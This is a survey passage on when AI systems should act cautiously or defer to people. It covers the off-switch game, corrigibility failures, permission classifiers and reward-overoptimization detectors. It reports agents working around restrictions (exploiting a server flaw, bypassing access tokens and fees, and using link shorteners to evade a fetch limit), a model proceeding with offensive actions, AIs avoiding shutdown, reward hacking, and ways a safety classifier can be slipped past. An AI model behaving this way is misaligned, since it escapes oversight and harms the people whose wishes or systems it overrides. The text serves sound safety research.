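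2. Lock the carpet and plan again. The new plan moves box 1 and opens door 2, so both become relevant.
3. Lock other combinations of the relevant features, plan again each time, and add any new feature that a plan changes.
4. Stop once the algorithm has covered every combination of relevant features without finding a new one.

The relevant features here are the carpet, door 2, and boxes 1 and 2. Box 3 and door 3 are excluded because the best plan would leave them unchanged whatever the user answered, so asking about them has zero value of information. The algorithm also avoids the mistake in the example of the two covered coins. Permission to move box 1 is useless unless the robot may also open door 2, and the algorithm detects this by trying combinations.

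Zhang and colleagues prove that the algorithm finds every plan that could turn out best. In the worst case, the work doubles with each relevant feature, but irrelevant features add little. In the example, the robot can skip 11 of the 16 combinations because an earlier plan covers them.

If the robot can ask about only $k$ features, a second algorithm chooses which ones. For each possible set of questions, it calculates the most value the robot could lose, across all possible answers, by asking that set instead of another. It then picks the set for which this maximum loss is smallest.

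They tested this on 1,500 random maps of 36 cells, each with ten carpets. The second algorithm always found a set of questions as good as checking every possibility did, and it was much faster than checking them all when $k$ was larger. A simpler method that added features one by one did nearly as well for small $k$ but fell behind for larger $k$. The second algorithm's advantage was greatest when the robot could ask about four features and all ten carpets were relevant, and the choice of questions hardly mattered when the robot could ask about nearly everything.

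The robot changes nothing without permission, so its safety does not depend on which questions it asks. A poor approximation of the algorithm wastes questions but causes no harm. However, the method assumes the robot's world model is correct and its list of features is complete. If the cat is not on the list, the robot cannot ask about it or protect it.

### Caution before further training

Developers also use caution when training language models. In DPO, a coefficient $\beta$ controls how strongly training penalizes a model for moving away from a reference model. *Pessimism's Paradox* (Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues, 2026) reports that a model trained with a high $\beta$ is more likely to exploit a reward model later, contrary to a common assumption.

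They trained a 14-billion-parameter model with $\beta$ at 0.31, 1.00 and 2.38, then trained each version further on school mathematics problems, with the average score of three small reward models as the proxy reward and correct answers as the true reward. To measure reward hacking, they divided each reward by its starting value, subtracted the true reward from the proxy, and summed the positive gaps over time. The totals were 31.1, 43.0 and 145.8, so the most cautious model hacked the reward most by this measure.

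This is weak evidence. Three unrelated numbers are in increasing order by chance one time in six, so three settings cannot support the paper's claim of significance at the 5% level. The gap was also negative for most of training, so accuracy held up better than the proxy relative to where each started, which is the reverse of overoptimization and is left out of the totals. With the lowest $\beta$, the gap fell as low as −3 million, probably because the first batch contained no correct answers and the formula divided later accuracy by almost zero.

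The proposed explanation also has problems. Sahoo and colleagues argue that a high $\beta$ makes the model's responses less varied, and that further training exploits the reward models' disagreement about those responses. But the three models' outputs had almost the same entropy, between 0.81 and 0.82, and the proof in the paper's appendix implies that entropy rises with $\beta$. The penalty during the second stage also depended on $\beta$, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the first stage. It is still unclear whether early caution makes later training safer.

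### For and against blanket caution

The main argument for avoiding everything unfamiliar is that nobody has to list the harms. A value-of-information calculation fails when its utilities omit a harm, as with the assistant that had no record of a court order requiring the firm to keep a folder. An assistant that deletes only the kinds of folder it has seen its user delete might keep that folder. A designer who filters out uncertainty that seems irrelevant relies more on the system's own model of what matters than one who uses blanket caution.

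Cautious planning still relies on a description of what counts as new. Cohen and Hutter note that an agent in a complex environment hardly ever sees exactly the same state twice, so with too detailed a description, almost every situation counts as new and the system does nothing or asks constantly. If the description is too coarse, the system treats lava as a kind of dirt and doesn't recognize it as new.

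Caution can also sharply reduce performance where there is little risk. *UBP2* (2026) describes a robot-learning method that seeks out uncertainty during training. When its developers made the planner avoid uncertainty after training, success fell from 86% to 51% on one simulated task, 78% to 31% on another and 36% to 6% on a third, but barely changed on a fourth. They suspect that the method's uncertainty estimates help with exploration but don't reliably indicate risk. The tests measured only success, so they don't show what harm caution might have prevented.

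People inconvenienced by a safeguard have a reason to switch it off, as many Claude Code users did with its permission requests. Those requests interrupted people, whereas a cautious planner may only take longer routes, so people could have less reason to switch off its caution. But they probably would if the planner refused ordinary jobs because something in them was new.

In the example with the unfamiliar patch, going around loses 4 points if the patch is gravel and saves 16 if it is lava. If those are the only possibilities, going around is better on average when more than one new patch in five is lava. If the penalty for lava is 1,000 points instead of 20, that threshold drops to one in 250. A designer who can't list the possible harms may still be able to judge whether the worst of them would be closer to 20 points or 1,000, for instance by checking whether the system could undo the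 action.

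## When an AI system should defer to a person

An AI system can avoid options it doesn't understand, as a cautious planner does, or it can defer to a person who may understand them better. Deferring takes that person's time, and often the person would have made the same choice as the system. In the best-known model of this trade-off, a system can be extremely uncertain about an action and still gain nothing by asking.

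### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, consider a robot that could take an action worth $U$ to a person. The person knows $U$ and the robot doesn't, although its goal is to earn as much as possible for the person. It can do one of three things:

- act at once, bypassing the person, which earns $U$
- switch itself off, which earns 0
- propose the action and wait, so that the person can either allow it or switch the robot off

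A rational person allows the action only when $U$ is positive, so waiting earns $\max(U,0)$. If the robot decides alone, it earns the better of $\mathbb{E}[U]$ and 0. The gain from waiting is therefore

$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}[\max(U,0)] - \max(\mathbb{E}[U],0)$$

This is the expected value of perfect information for a choice between acting and switching off. To see when it is zero, let $B = \mathbb{E}[\max(U,0)]$ be the expected benefit of acting and $H = \mathbb{E}[\max(-U,0)]$ the expected harm, so that $\mathbb{E}[U] = B - H$. If $B$ is larger, the robot would otherwise act, and the gain is $B - (B - H) = H$. If $H$ is larger, the robot would otherwise switch off, and the gain is $B$. Either way,

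$$\Delta = \min(B, H)$$

The robot gains by waiting only if the action might help and might also do harm.

Suppose an assistant can fix the broken links in a user's report, which would be worth from 10 to 110 points, with every value equally likely. It can also rewrite the introduction, which would be worth from −10 to 10 points.

| | Fix the links | Rewrite the introduction |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of $U$ | 833 | 33 |
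| Average if the assistant decides alone | 60 | 0 |
| Average if the assistant asks | 60 | 2.5 |
| Gain from asking | 0 | 2.5 |

The user would approve the links whatever their exact value, so asking about them would not change the decision. A system that asked only when the variance exceeded 100 would ask about the links but rewrite the introduction without permission.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that a more uncertain robot has a stronger incentive to leave its off switch alone. This holds in their main example because the robot's belief about $U$ is Gaussian, which always leaves some chance of both harm and benefit. Even then, the gain from deferring depends as much on the average as on the spread. With a standard deviation of 10, the gain is 4.0 points if the average is 0, 0.8 if it is 10, and 0.004 if it is 30.

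The gain from deferring also requires the person's choice to depend on $U$. If the person were just as likely to switch the system off whether the action was good or bad, deferring would never beat the better of acting and switching off.

### People who make mistakes

People sometimes stop a good action or allow a bad one. For example, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues write that a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool shouldn't show the toddler a big red off switch.

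Suppose an assistant wants to publish a web page. The page is worth 10 points if it is correct, −30 if it contains a serious mistake, and 0 if it is not published. If the assistant thinks a serious mistake is 10% likely, publishing is worth 6 points on average. Asking an editor who never errs is worth 9, and asking one who makes the wrong decision a fraction $e$ of the time is worth $9 - 12e$, so the assistant should ask if the editor is wrong less than 25% of the time. If the chance of a serious mistake is only 1%, it should ask only if the editor is wrong less than about 3% of the time, because an editor who errs more often would lose more points by rejecting good pages than they would save by catching bad ones.

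For a Gaussian belief with average $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the paper separates the two effects. Let $\pi(U)$ be the probability that the person allows an action worth $U$. For any smooth function $f$ and Gaussian $U$, $\mathbb{E}[U f(U)] = \mu\,\mathbb{E}[f(U)] + \sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}[f'(U)]$. Putting $\pi$ in place of $f$ and subtracting what the robot would earn alone gives

$$\Delta = \sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}[\pi'(U)] - |\mu|\,P(\text{the person overrides the robot})$$

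The first term is large when the robot is uncertain and the person's approval depends strongly on $U$. The second is what the robot would lose if the person overrode it at random. If the robot is certain of $U$, the first term is zero, so the robot waits only for someone who never makes mistakes. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the solution to any belief and any pattern of human error, and finds that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

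Designers can't solve this by making the robot as uncertain as possible. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched what the evidence justified. Extra uncertainty gave it a stronger incentive to wait but made it worse at choosing what to propose, and the loss grew with the number of actions available.

Even a perfectly rational person may lack information that the robot has. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) shows that a robot can then have a reason to disable its off switch. For example, suppose an assistant knows whether a software update has been through testing, and a manager knows whether there is a customer demonstration that day. Each is equally likely to be the case or not. Installing the update is worth:

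| | No demonstration | Demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| Tested update | 3 | 1 |
| Untested update | 3 | −5 |

If the assistant always asks but can't say whether the update is tested, the manager will refuse on demonstration days, because installing is then worth −2 points on average. This policy averages 1.5 points. If the assistant instead installs tested updates without asking and asks only about untested ones, the average rises to 1.75. A simple remedy here is to let the assistant report the test result, since the manager would then always decide correctly.

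### Obedience and missing features

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot that receives an order at each step and decides whether to follow it, using all the orders so far to estimate what the person wants. If the person is rational, the best robot always obeys. If the person makes mistakes, a robot with a correct model can do better by sometimes disobeying. In simulations, such a robot obeyed less and less as it learned, until it followed only the right orders.

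How well a robot judges when to defer depends on its list of features, the things it thinks the person might care about. When Milli and colleagues left features off the list, the robot disobeyed too often and could do worse than one that always obeyed. For example, if a person tells a delivery robot to take a longer road because a cat is asleep on the shorter one, a robot without cats on its list may see the order as a mistake and disobey. When the researchers added irrelevant features, the robot obeyed more than necessary but still did better than one that always obeyed. A designer who is unsure what matters should therefore include too many features rather than too few.

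Milli and colleagues also suggest a test for missing features. The robot obeys for a trial period and, for each order, checks whether the preferences that best explain that order alone would lead it to choose the ordered action. If its list of features is complete, they nearly always should. If they often don't, the robot keeps obeying after the trial. In their simulations, a trial of ten orders improved results when features were missing and did no harm when none were.

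The test relies on maximum likelihood estimation, which picks the preferences that make the person's orders most probable. With this method, the robot also acts the same way even if it is wrong about how often the person errs. The theoretically optimal robot has neither advantage, so a designer who doubts the model may do better with the simpler method.

### A robot with the wrong reward

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, shows how a programming error can remove a robot's incentive to defer. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), the general framework behind the off-switch game, a robot tries to maximize a person's reward without knowing what it is. In Carey's example, an action is worth 2 points to one type of person and −50 to another, and the two types are equally likely. There is a 10% chance that a sign error makes the robot calculate these values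 as 2 and 54.

| | Correct reward | Reward with the sign error |
|---|---|---|
| Possible values of $U$ | 2 or −50 | 2 or 54 |
| Variance | 676 | 676 |
| Gain from waiting, as the robot calculates it | 1 | 0 |

The faulty robot is as uncertain as the working one, but nothing it is uncertain about could make the action a bad idea. Carey's robot also assumes that people occasionally give random orders, so it calculates that waiting can only do harm. It ignores an order to shut down, which loses 50 points 5% of the time and so lowers the average by 2.5 points. Since nobody can earn more than 2 points in this game, the average is negative whatever instructions people give.

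For comparison, Carey then considers a robot whose software forces it to shut down when ordered to. People can tell it to take a safe alternative worth 1 point, and shut it down if it does something else. This earns 1 point when the robot works and 0 when it doesn't, for an average of 0.9.

The working robot shows that uncertainty can produce deference when the model is right. But an off switch is mainly useful when the model is wrong, and Carey argues that designers would have to make the system uncertain about everything that could possibly matter. *Human Control* (2023) gives conditions that would guarantee a CIRL system shuts down when it should. One is that the person never asks for an unnecessary shutdown, and another is that the system knows everything the person has observed, but neither is likely to hold all the time.

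### When the system can learn for itself

Deferring is less valuable to a system that can get the same information another way. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with other sources of information might disable its off switch, learn what it needs and then decide. *Problem of fully updated deference*, an entry in the online AI alignment reference Arbital, develops this into a general objection.

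In Arbital's example, an AI is unsure which of three goals is correct. It starts pursuing one, sees its programmers approach the off switch, and concludes that one of the other two is correct. Suppose a compromise between those two would score 40 points whichever is correct. People know the correct goal and would score 60 by pursuing it themselves, so the AI should accept shutdown. But if it could score 90 by avoiding shutdown and learning the correct goal from observing people, it would do that instead.

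Arbital points out that the obvious fix, stopping the AI from learning the goal by observation, conflicts with the reason for deferring. The AI accepts shutdown because it expects people to act on the correct goal, and if they do, their behavior is evidence of what the goal is. Uncertainty that no evidence could resolve doesn't help either, because the AI would maximize the average over the goals that remain possible.

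Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates the objection with an AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favorite color. The AI is unsure which color that is, so it might have a reason to ask. But it is certain that it should make paperclips, and no answer about color would make it stop.

Defenders of the uncertainty approach reply that an AI that considers the true goal possible and learns correctly will eventually pursue what people want, so avoiding shutdown will have been the right decision. Learning leads to disaster only when the AI's starting beliefs exclude the true goal or lead it to misread the evidence, which is the problem Carey describes. The reply is correct, but it means that deference stops protecting people in the cases where they most need it. As of 2017, according to Arbital, nobody had proposed starting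 beliefs that would reliably lead an AI to the right values.

Defenders can also argue that systems are far from learning everything about human values, so deference could be useful for a long time. Arbital answers that a sufficiently capable AI would predict what it will learn and start resisting early. This objection applies less to an agent that is only asking which of two files its user meant, and most questions that agents ask today are of this kind.

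### Learning when a person would do better

The off-switch game assumes that the system has a model of the person's goals and mistakes. When people have already judged many similar cases, a system can learn from those judgments when to defer. In 2020, Mozannar and Sontag described a way to do this in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*.

They give a classifier one extra output, "defer", alongside the possible labels. For a case $x$ with correct label $y$ and a person's answer $m$, training minimizes

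$$\mathcal{L} = -\log q_y(x) - \mathbf{1}[m=y]\,\log q_{\text{defer}}(x)$$

where the outputs $q$ add up to one, and $\mathbf{1}[m=y]$ is 1 if the person was right and 0 otherwise. Let $h(x)$ be the probability that the person is right about cases like $x$. A weighted sum of logarithms like this is lowest when each output is proportional to its weight, so the best outputs are

$$q_y(x) = \frac{P(y \mid x)}{1+h(x)}, \qquad q_{\text{defer}}(x) = \frac{h(x)}{1+h(x)}$$

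The system uses whichever output is largest, so it defers when the person is more likely to be right than the model's best guess, not whenever the model is unsure.

Suppose a model reads two scans. One is badly blurred, and the model reads such scans correctly 70% of the time and a radiologist 60%. The other shows a rare condition, which the model gets right 85% of the time and the radiologist 98%. A rule that refers the scan the model is less confident about would send the radiologist the blurred one and make the result worse. Learning to defer would refer the scan of the rare condition, because the radiologist is more accurate on it than the model.

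*DEGRE* (Nguyen Hong, Bach and colleagues, 2026), a system for medical images, takes the simpler approach of predicting only the model's own mistakes. It trains a small network on the highest probability in an ensemble's average prediction and the entropy of that prediction. Across twelve sets of images, this reduced a standard measure of errors among accepted cases by an average of 68% compared with an ordinary confidence threshold. The measure doesn't account for who reads the rejected images, so it can't show whether a doctor would do better on them.

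The two inputs also omit much of the information an ensemble could provide. Both are calculated from the average prediction, which is 50% whether every model predicts 50% or half predict 0% and half predict 100%. With only two possible labels, each input can be calculated from the other. Neither input can reveal a confident error that every model shares.

Learning to defer needs records of how well people perform. Those records may not apply to a new reviewer, or to the same reviewer at the end of a long day.

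### Asking before a mistake that can't be undone

A system that learns by trial and error will eventually make every kind of mistake, including irreversible ones. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024), Plaut, Zhu and Russell examine how much help would prevent the irreversible mistakes. At each step, their agent either acts or asks a mentor what to do. Each step's score is the chance of avoiding catastrophe at that step, and the agent tries to maximize the product of these scores.

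An agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe over many steps is the product of its chances at each step, which can be far lower than their average. An agent with a 99.9% chance at each step has only a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 steps. Raising the chance per step to 99.99% raises the overall chance to 90%.

"Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help" proves that, in general, an agent must either keep asking a mentor for help at a constant rate or be almost certain to cause a catastrophe. If the mentor's behavior is simple enough to learn by standard methods, and what is safe in one situation is also fairly safe in similar ones, the agent's rate of asking can approach zero while its overall chance of avoiding catastrophe approaches the mentor's. Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent also asks its mentor less often over time, but they gave no bound on how long that takes.

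The agent asks when no advice from a similar situation supports the action it is considering. It doesn't need to know how bad the outcome could be, but its measure of similarity must reflect danger. If it treats thin ice as similar to thick ice, it will rely on advice that thick ice is safe to walk on and won't ask before walking on thin ice.

### Attention as a budget

Whether a question is worth asking depends on what else the person could do with the time. If asking about choice $i$ gains $g_i$ points on average and takes $t_i$ minutes, a good way to use limited time is to ask the questions with the highest $g_i/t_i$ first. Suppose a reviewer who is always right has five minutes for three requests:

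| Request | System's confidence | Loss if wrong | Time | Gain per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose a font | 50% | 1 | 1 minute | 0.5 |
| Restart a test server | 90% | 20 | 1 minute | 2 |
| Email 5,000 customers | 98% | 2,000 | 5 minutes | 8 |

Checking only the email gains 40 points, while starting with the choices the system is least confident about gains 2.5 and leaves too little time to check the email. In practice, the reviewer's time is harder to budget, because each extra request can make the reviewer less careful with the others.

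Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that Claude Code, a coding agent, stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones. It also stopped itself more often than users interrupted it. Anthropic takes this as a sign that the model has some awareness of its own uncertainty, but warns that it may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments.

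Complexity is not the same as danger, though. Writing a compiler is complicated but easy to undo, while emailing the wrong customer is simple and permanent. The most common reasons for stopping had little to do with preventing harm:

| Why Claude Code stopped | Share of stops |
|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
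| To ask for missing credentials or access | 12% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% |

Asking the user to choose between approaches may still be well worthwhile, since they often know which one they want. But these figures can't show whether the agent asks more often when a mistake would be more serious.

Anthropic also analyzed nearly a million actions by agents that other companies had built on its models. A person appeared to be involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones, partly because nobody can approve every step of a long job. Only 0.8% of actions appeared irreversible, so reviewing all of those would mean checking one action in 125 instead of approving every command. However, Claude itself made these classifications, and an agent would have to recognize an irreversible action before taking it.

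Experienced Claude Code users relied less on approving each step. The share of sessions with full automatic approval rose from about 20% among new users to over 40% among those with 750 sessions, while interruptions rose from 5% to 9% of turns. Anthropic reasonably interprets this as a move from approving actions in advance to watching and stepping in when needed. Stepping in works well for a bad file edit, which can be undone, but not for an email that has already been sent.

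### Sorting requests by what could go wrong

Newer permission systems choose which actions to check based on the action itself as well as the agent's uncertainty. In Claude Code's auto mode, the agent can read files and make edits within a project without a check, because users can review and reverse those edits. A separate model checks riskier actions, such as shell commands and changes outside the project, and blocks any that could do damage and that the user hasn't authorized.

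In Anthropic's tests, this classifier blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by its employees' agents. It missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but misclassified the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks an agent to clean up a proposed code change has not necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

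Questions about consent are a good use of a person's time, because the user knows what they meant and the system can only infer it. When auto mode blocks an action, it first tells the agent to find a safer method, and asks the user only after three blocked actions in a row or 20 in total. This avoids interrupting the user when there is a safe alternative, but gives the agent several more chances to find an action that the classifier will miss.

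Cursor, a company that makes an AI code editor, uses a similar arrangement. Its classifier blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews, and about 7% of conversations that use this arrangement are interrupted at least once. These rates show that such systems can ask much less often. To show that the systems ask at the right times, companies would also need to report how often an interruption prevented a serious mistake and how many serious mistakes happened without an interruption.

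### Agents that worked around a restriction

Some agents have carried on when they should have stopped. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published in October, describes four kinds of incident:

- running commands on a server by exploiting a basic software flaw
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website
- getting around a restriction to reach data that required an access token or a fee
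- using link-shortening services to avoid limits on a tool for fetching web pages

Anthropic says these cases had minimal real-world impact. In one, according to IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a police department a tip about a homicide, writing that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description.

A request for an access token or payment is evidence that the owner doesn't want everyone to have the data. In the off-switch game, a robot that cares about the person's wishes treats being stopped as information about $U$, the value of its action to that person. An agent that looks for another way to get the data treats the restriction as an obstacle to its task. Better uncertainty estimates would help if the agent had failed to notice that it might be doing something wrong, but not if it noticed and continued.

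A model can state a decision-relevant uncertainty without acting on it. While assessing separate, more serious cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic edited a transcript to give Claude Mythos 5 stronger evidence that its surroundings were real. The model acknowledged that real harm was more likely but went ahead with offensive actions. Anthropic considers such behavior unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told the model to carry out a cyberattack. In some of the incidents, models did try to stop.

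### Rules for stopping

A rule can require a system to stop regardless of how uncertain it is. For example, Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, published in September 2026, requires models to accept shutdown and to fail a task rather than work around the rules, as THE Journal reported that month. Under such a rule, an agent that can't open a page without paying should report that it couldn't finish, even if it is sure the user would want the data.

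This rule is safer when the system's own judgement has failed. Carey's faulty robot calculated that waiting was worthless, and only the forced shutdown prevented the loss. But the rule also applies when stopping achieves nothing, such as when a restriction is an error that its owner would lift. Asking the owner can recover some of what is lost by stopping, if there is time and somebody answers.

A written rule is also weaker than the forced shutdown in Carey's example. Training a model on a code of conduct makes it more likely to stop, but the model still has to recognize that the rule applies. An agent might treat a link-shortening service as an ordinary tool rather than a way around a limit. Auto mode combines a written rule with a forced stop. It instructs the agent not to try to get around a blocked action, though the agent may not obey, and separate software stops the agent after too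 many blocked actions.

Even enforced rules can fail if the system can avoid the situation in which they apply. When Carey gave the faulty robot a route that bypassed the off switch, it took that route. Carey also tried giving the robot as much reward for shutting down as it expected to get by continuing. This worked if avoiding the switch slightly reduced the robot's reward, but the robot avoided the switch if doing so brought even a tiny benefit, such as being able to reuse the switch's parts.

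## Detecting overoptimization

A developer who trains a language model against a reward model should stop when the true reward begins to fall, but can see only the proxy reward, which usually keeps rising. A stopping rule therefore needs a detector of overoptimization, which is a measurement that signals the fall in the true reward without requiring anyone to know the true reward.

A detector can raise a false alarm while responses are still improving, or fail to alert when they are getting worse. A quantity that rises throughout training doesn't help detect overoptimization, because it rises just as steadily before the true reward peaks as afterward.

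### The shape of the problem

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how the true reward rises and falls. Human labels were too expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people, a design that Coste and colleagues later copied. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses. The researchers trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90% of these labels, optimized a language model of 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy, and scored the results with the gold model.

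Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized model and the starting model. The gold score followed one curve for best-of-n sampling and another for reinforcement learning:

$$R_{\text{bon}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ between the two methods and depend on the proxy's size and training data. For best-of-n, the divergence is $\log n - (n-1)/n$. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it then correctly predicted the results up to $n = 60{,}000$.

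Setting the slopes to zero puts the peaks at $d^* = \alpha/2\beta$ for best-of-n and $d^* = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ for reinforcement learning. The best-of-n formula can also be written as

$$R_{\text{bon}}(d) = \frac{\alpha^2}{4\beta} - \beta\,(d - d^*)^2$$

so the loss from stopping in the wrong place grows with the square of the distance from the peak. Suppose $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.2$. The gold score then peaks at 1.25 with about 1,400 responses per prompt. It is 1.05 with 25 responses and 1.20 with 22,000. A detector can therefore be somewhat early or late at little cost, but at $d = 5$ the whole gain has gone.

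These curves describe overoptimization but can't detect it, because nobody can fit $\alpha$ and $\beta$ without gold scores. They do show what kind of error a detector has to find. Suppose the proxy $\hat r$ is the true quality $q$ plus independent noise $z$, both Gaussian with an average of zero. Then

$$\mathbb{E}[q \mid \hat r] = \hat r\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(q)}{\mathrm{Var}(q) + \mathrm{Var}(z)}$$

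which always rises with $\hat r$. With errors like these, optimization gains less than the proxy promises but never makes responses worse. The gold scores did fall, so the proxy's errors must have been of another kind. They might, for instance, be larger for responses unlike those in the training data.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the curve describing overoptimization in reinforcement learning also fits methods such as DPO, using GPT-4's preferences as the true reward. Correcting for response length did not remove the overoptimization. A developer who uses DPO has no proxy score or ensemble to monitor.

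### Distance from the starting model

The simplest signal is the KL divergence, which can work as a limit when the reward model and training method stay the same. Gao and colleagues found that the gold score peaked at almost the same divergence for language models of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters.

A KL divergence limit chosen for one method doesn't carry over to another. Reinforcement learning produced far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same amount of optimization, so a limit chosen for best-of-n would stop reinforcement learning much too early. KL divergence also doesn't measure how much a change matters. Switching to British spelling increases it without making the model better or worse, and a small, targeted change can alter the model's behavior substantially.

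Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, ask how much KL divergence a given amount of preference data can justify. In their model, true rewards are Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma$, and a fraction $p$ of all responses suit any given prompt. With $M$ comparisons and a KL budget of $K$, the average gain over the starting model is at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

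The second limit comes from the number of responses in the data. The comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses, of which about $2pM$ suit the prompt, and the data contain no information about any others. The learner can therefore do no better than pick the best of those $2pM$. The bound on the largest error in best-of-n sampling also applies to the best reward among these responses, with $2pM$ in place of $n$. Once $K$ reaches about $\log(pM)$, a larger budget adds risk without raising this limit.

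The experiments testing this prediction used a gold model with 70 billion parameters, proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, and 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, the predicted $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gold score, compared with 80.3% for $\sqrt{M}$. Since $\log M$ explained 99.0%, the data don't determine the exact formula, but they do show that the gain grows very slowly with $M$.

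A developer could use this result to set a KL limit before training. By the formula, 500 times as much data justifies only about 6.2 more nats of divergence. The evidence for such a limit is indirect. The fits concern the height of the peak, but setting a limit requires knowing the KL divergence at which the peak occurs. Aouad and colleagues also selected or reweighted responses from a fixed language model instead of training one, and they used no human labels.

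### When uncertainty bounds error

Using ensemble disagreement as a detector assumes that reward models make larger errors where they are more uncertain. Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, states this assumption explicitly:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,|\hat R(s,a) - R^*(s,a)|\,\big] \le f\big(\sigma_m(s,a),\ \sigma_h(s,a)\big)$$

Here $\hat R$ is the proxy reward for action $a$ in state $s$, and $R^*$ is the true reward. $\sigma_m$ is the disagreement between networks that predict the action's long-term value, $\sigma_h$ is the disagreement between human annotators, and $f$ increases with both. Singha's method gives a reward less weight as either kind of disagreement rises. It reduced reward hacking by up to 93.6% in tests that included small grid worlds and simulated robots.

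A large enough $f$ satisfies the inequality, but the bound is useful only if $f$ is close to zero when the reward models agree. Suppose three reward models all give the cheerful answer about medicines a 9 when it deserves a 6. The error is 3 points and the disagreement is zero, so $f(0,0)$ must be at least 3. Since $f$ is increasing, the bound is at least 3 for every other response too, so low disagreement can't show that any score is off by less than 3 points. Afrin and Shihab proved that no formula for combining the scores can fix this.

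Another weakness of Singha's value networks is that they all learn from the same proxy reward. Their predictions can differ on how much of it an action will earn, but not on whether earning it is good. In Singha's example, a cleaning robot hides rubbish because its reward depends on how clean the room looks. After a thousand rooms, the networks have plenty of data on hiding rubbish and all predict that it earns the full reward. Annotators could still object, but only if they see more than the tidy room. The annotators in the experiments were simulated, so the results can't show whether real people would disagree in cases where the proxy reward is wrong.

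The assumption is most plausible when errors come from a lack of data and each model makes different errors. Even then, the link may be weak, as it was for the summaries that Gleave and Irving studied.

Optimization can weaken the link further. Suppose the assumption holds for 999 of every 1,000 ordinary responses, but every model badly overrates the remaining one, which outscores all the others. A single draw produces such a response 0.1% of the time, but best-of-1,000 sampling selects one 63% of the time. A developer who checked the assumption on ordinary responses would hardly notice the exception.

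Disagreement also causes false alarms when the models differ only in their prompt offsets or in how far ahead they score a response they all rank first.

### Distance inside a reward model

Another kind of detector looks at how a reward model represents responses internally. Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *InfoRM*, train a reward model that first compresses the text into a short representation $S$ and then calculates the score from that. The training objective is

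$$I(S;Y) - \beta\, I(X;S \mid Y)$$

where $X$ is the text, $Y$ is the human preference and $I$ is mutual information. The first term keeps whatever helps to predict preferences, and the second discards the rest. In principle, a change of spelling that affects nobody's preference should then move a response very little.

Miao and colleagues asked GPT-4 to identify overoptimized responses, which it did by looking for excessive caution, departures from what the user wanted, and repetitive or meaningless text. Most of these responses lay far from the starting model's outputs in the compressed representation. To measure this without GPT-4, Miao and colleagues group the trained model's outputs into clusters $C_i$, find the distance $d_i$ from each cluster's center to the nearest output of the starting model, and calculate the Cluster Separation Index:

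$$\mathrm{CSI} = \sum_i |C_i|\, d_i$$

If 100 outputs form one cluster at a distance of 0.5, the index is 50. If ten of them turn into near-identical refusals at a distance of 8, it rises to 125. The index grows with the number of outputs, so a developer has to use the same number each time.

In one training run with an ordinary reward model, the index jumped between steps 600 and 700 and stayed high. Miao and colleagues describe this as timely detection. But the index measures distant outputs, so a jump when they appeared doesn't by itself show that quality fell at that point. Distance in an ordinary reward model's representation was also only weakly related to overoptimization, so a developer has to train a compressed model to do the monitoring. Even then, the index reacts with some delay.

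A follow-up, Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, replaces the clusters with a statistical test for each response:

$$D_M(s) = \sqrt{(s - \mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (s - \mu)}$$

This is the Mahalanobis distance, where $s$ is the response's representation, and $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are the average and covariance of the starting model's representations. A shift counts for more in directions where the starting model's representations vary little. If those representations are Gaussian, the squared distance follows a known distribution, so the test can flag responses at distances that the starting model's own responses would reach less than 1% of the time. The share of flagged responses measures reward hacking. In tests with four language models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and 15 datasets, responses that GPT-4 labelled as hacked had much larger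 distances than the others.

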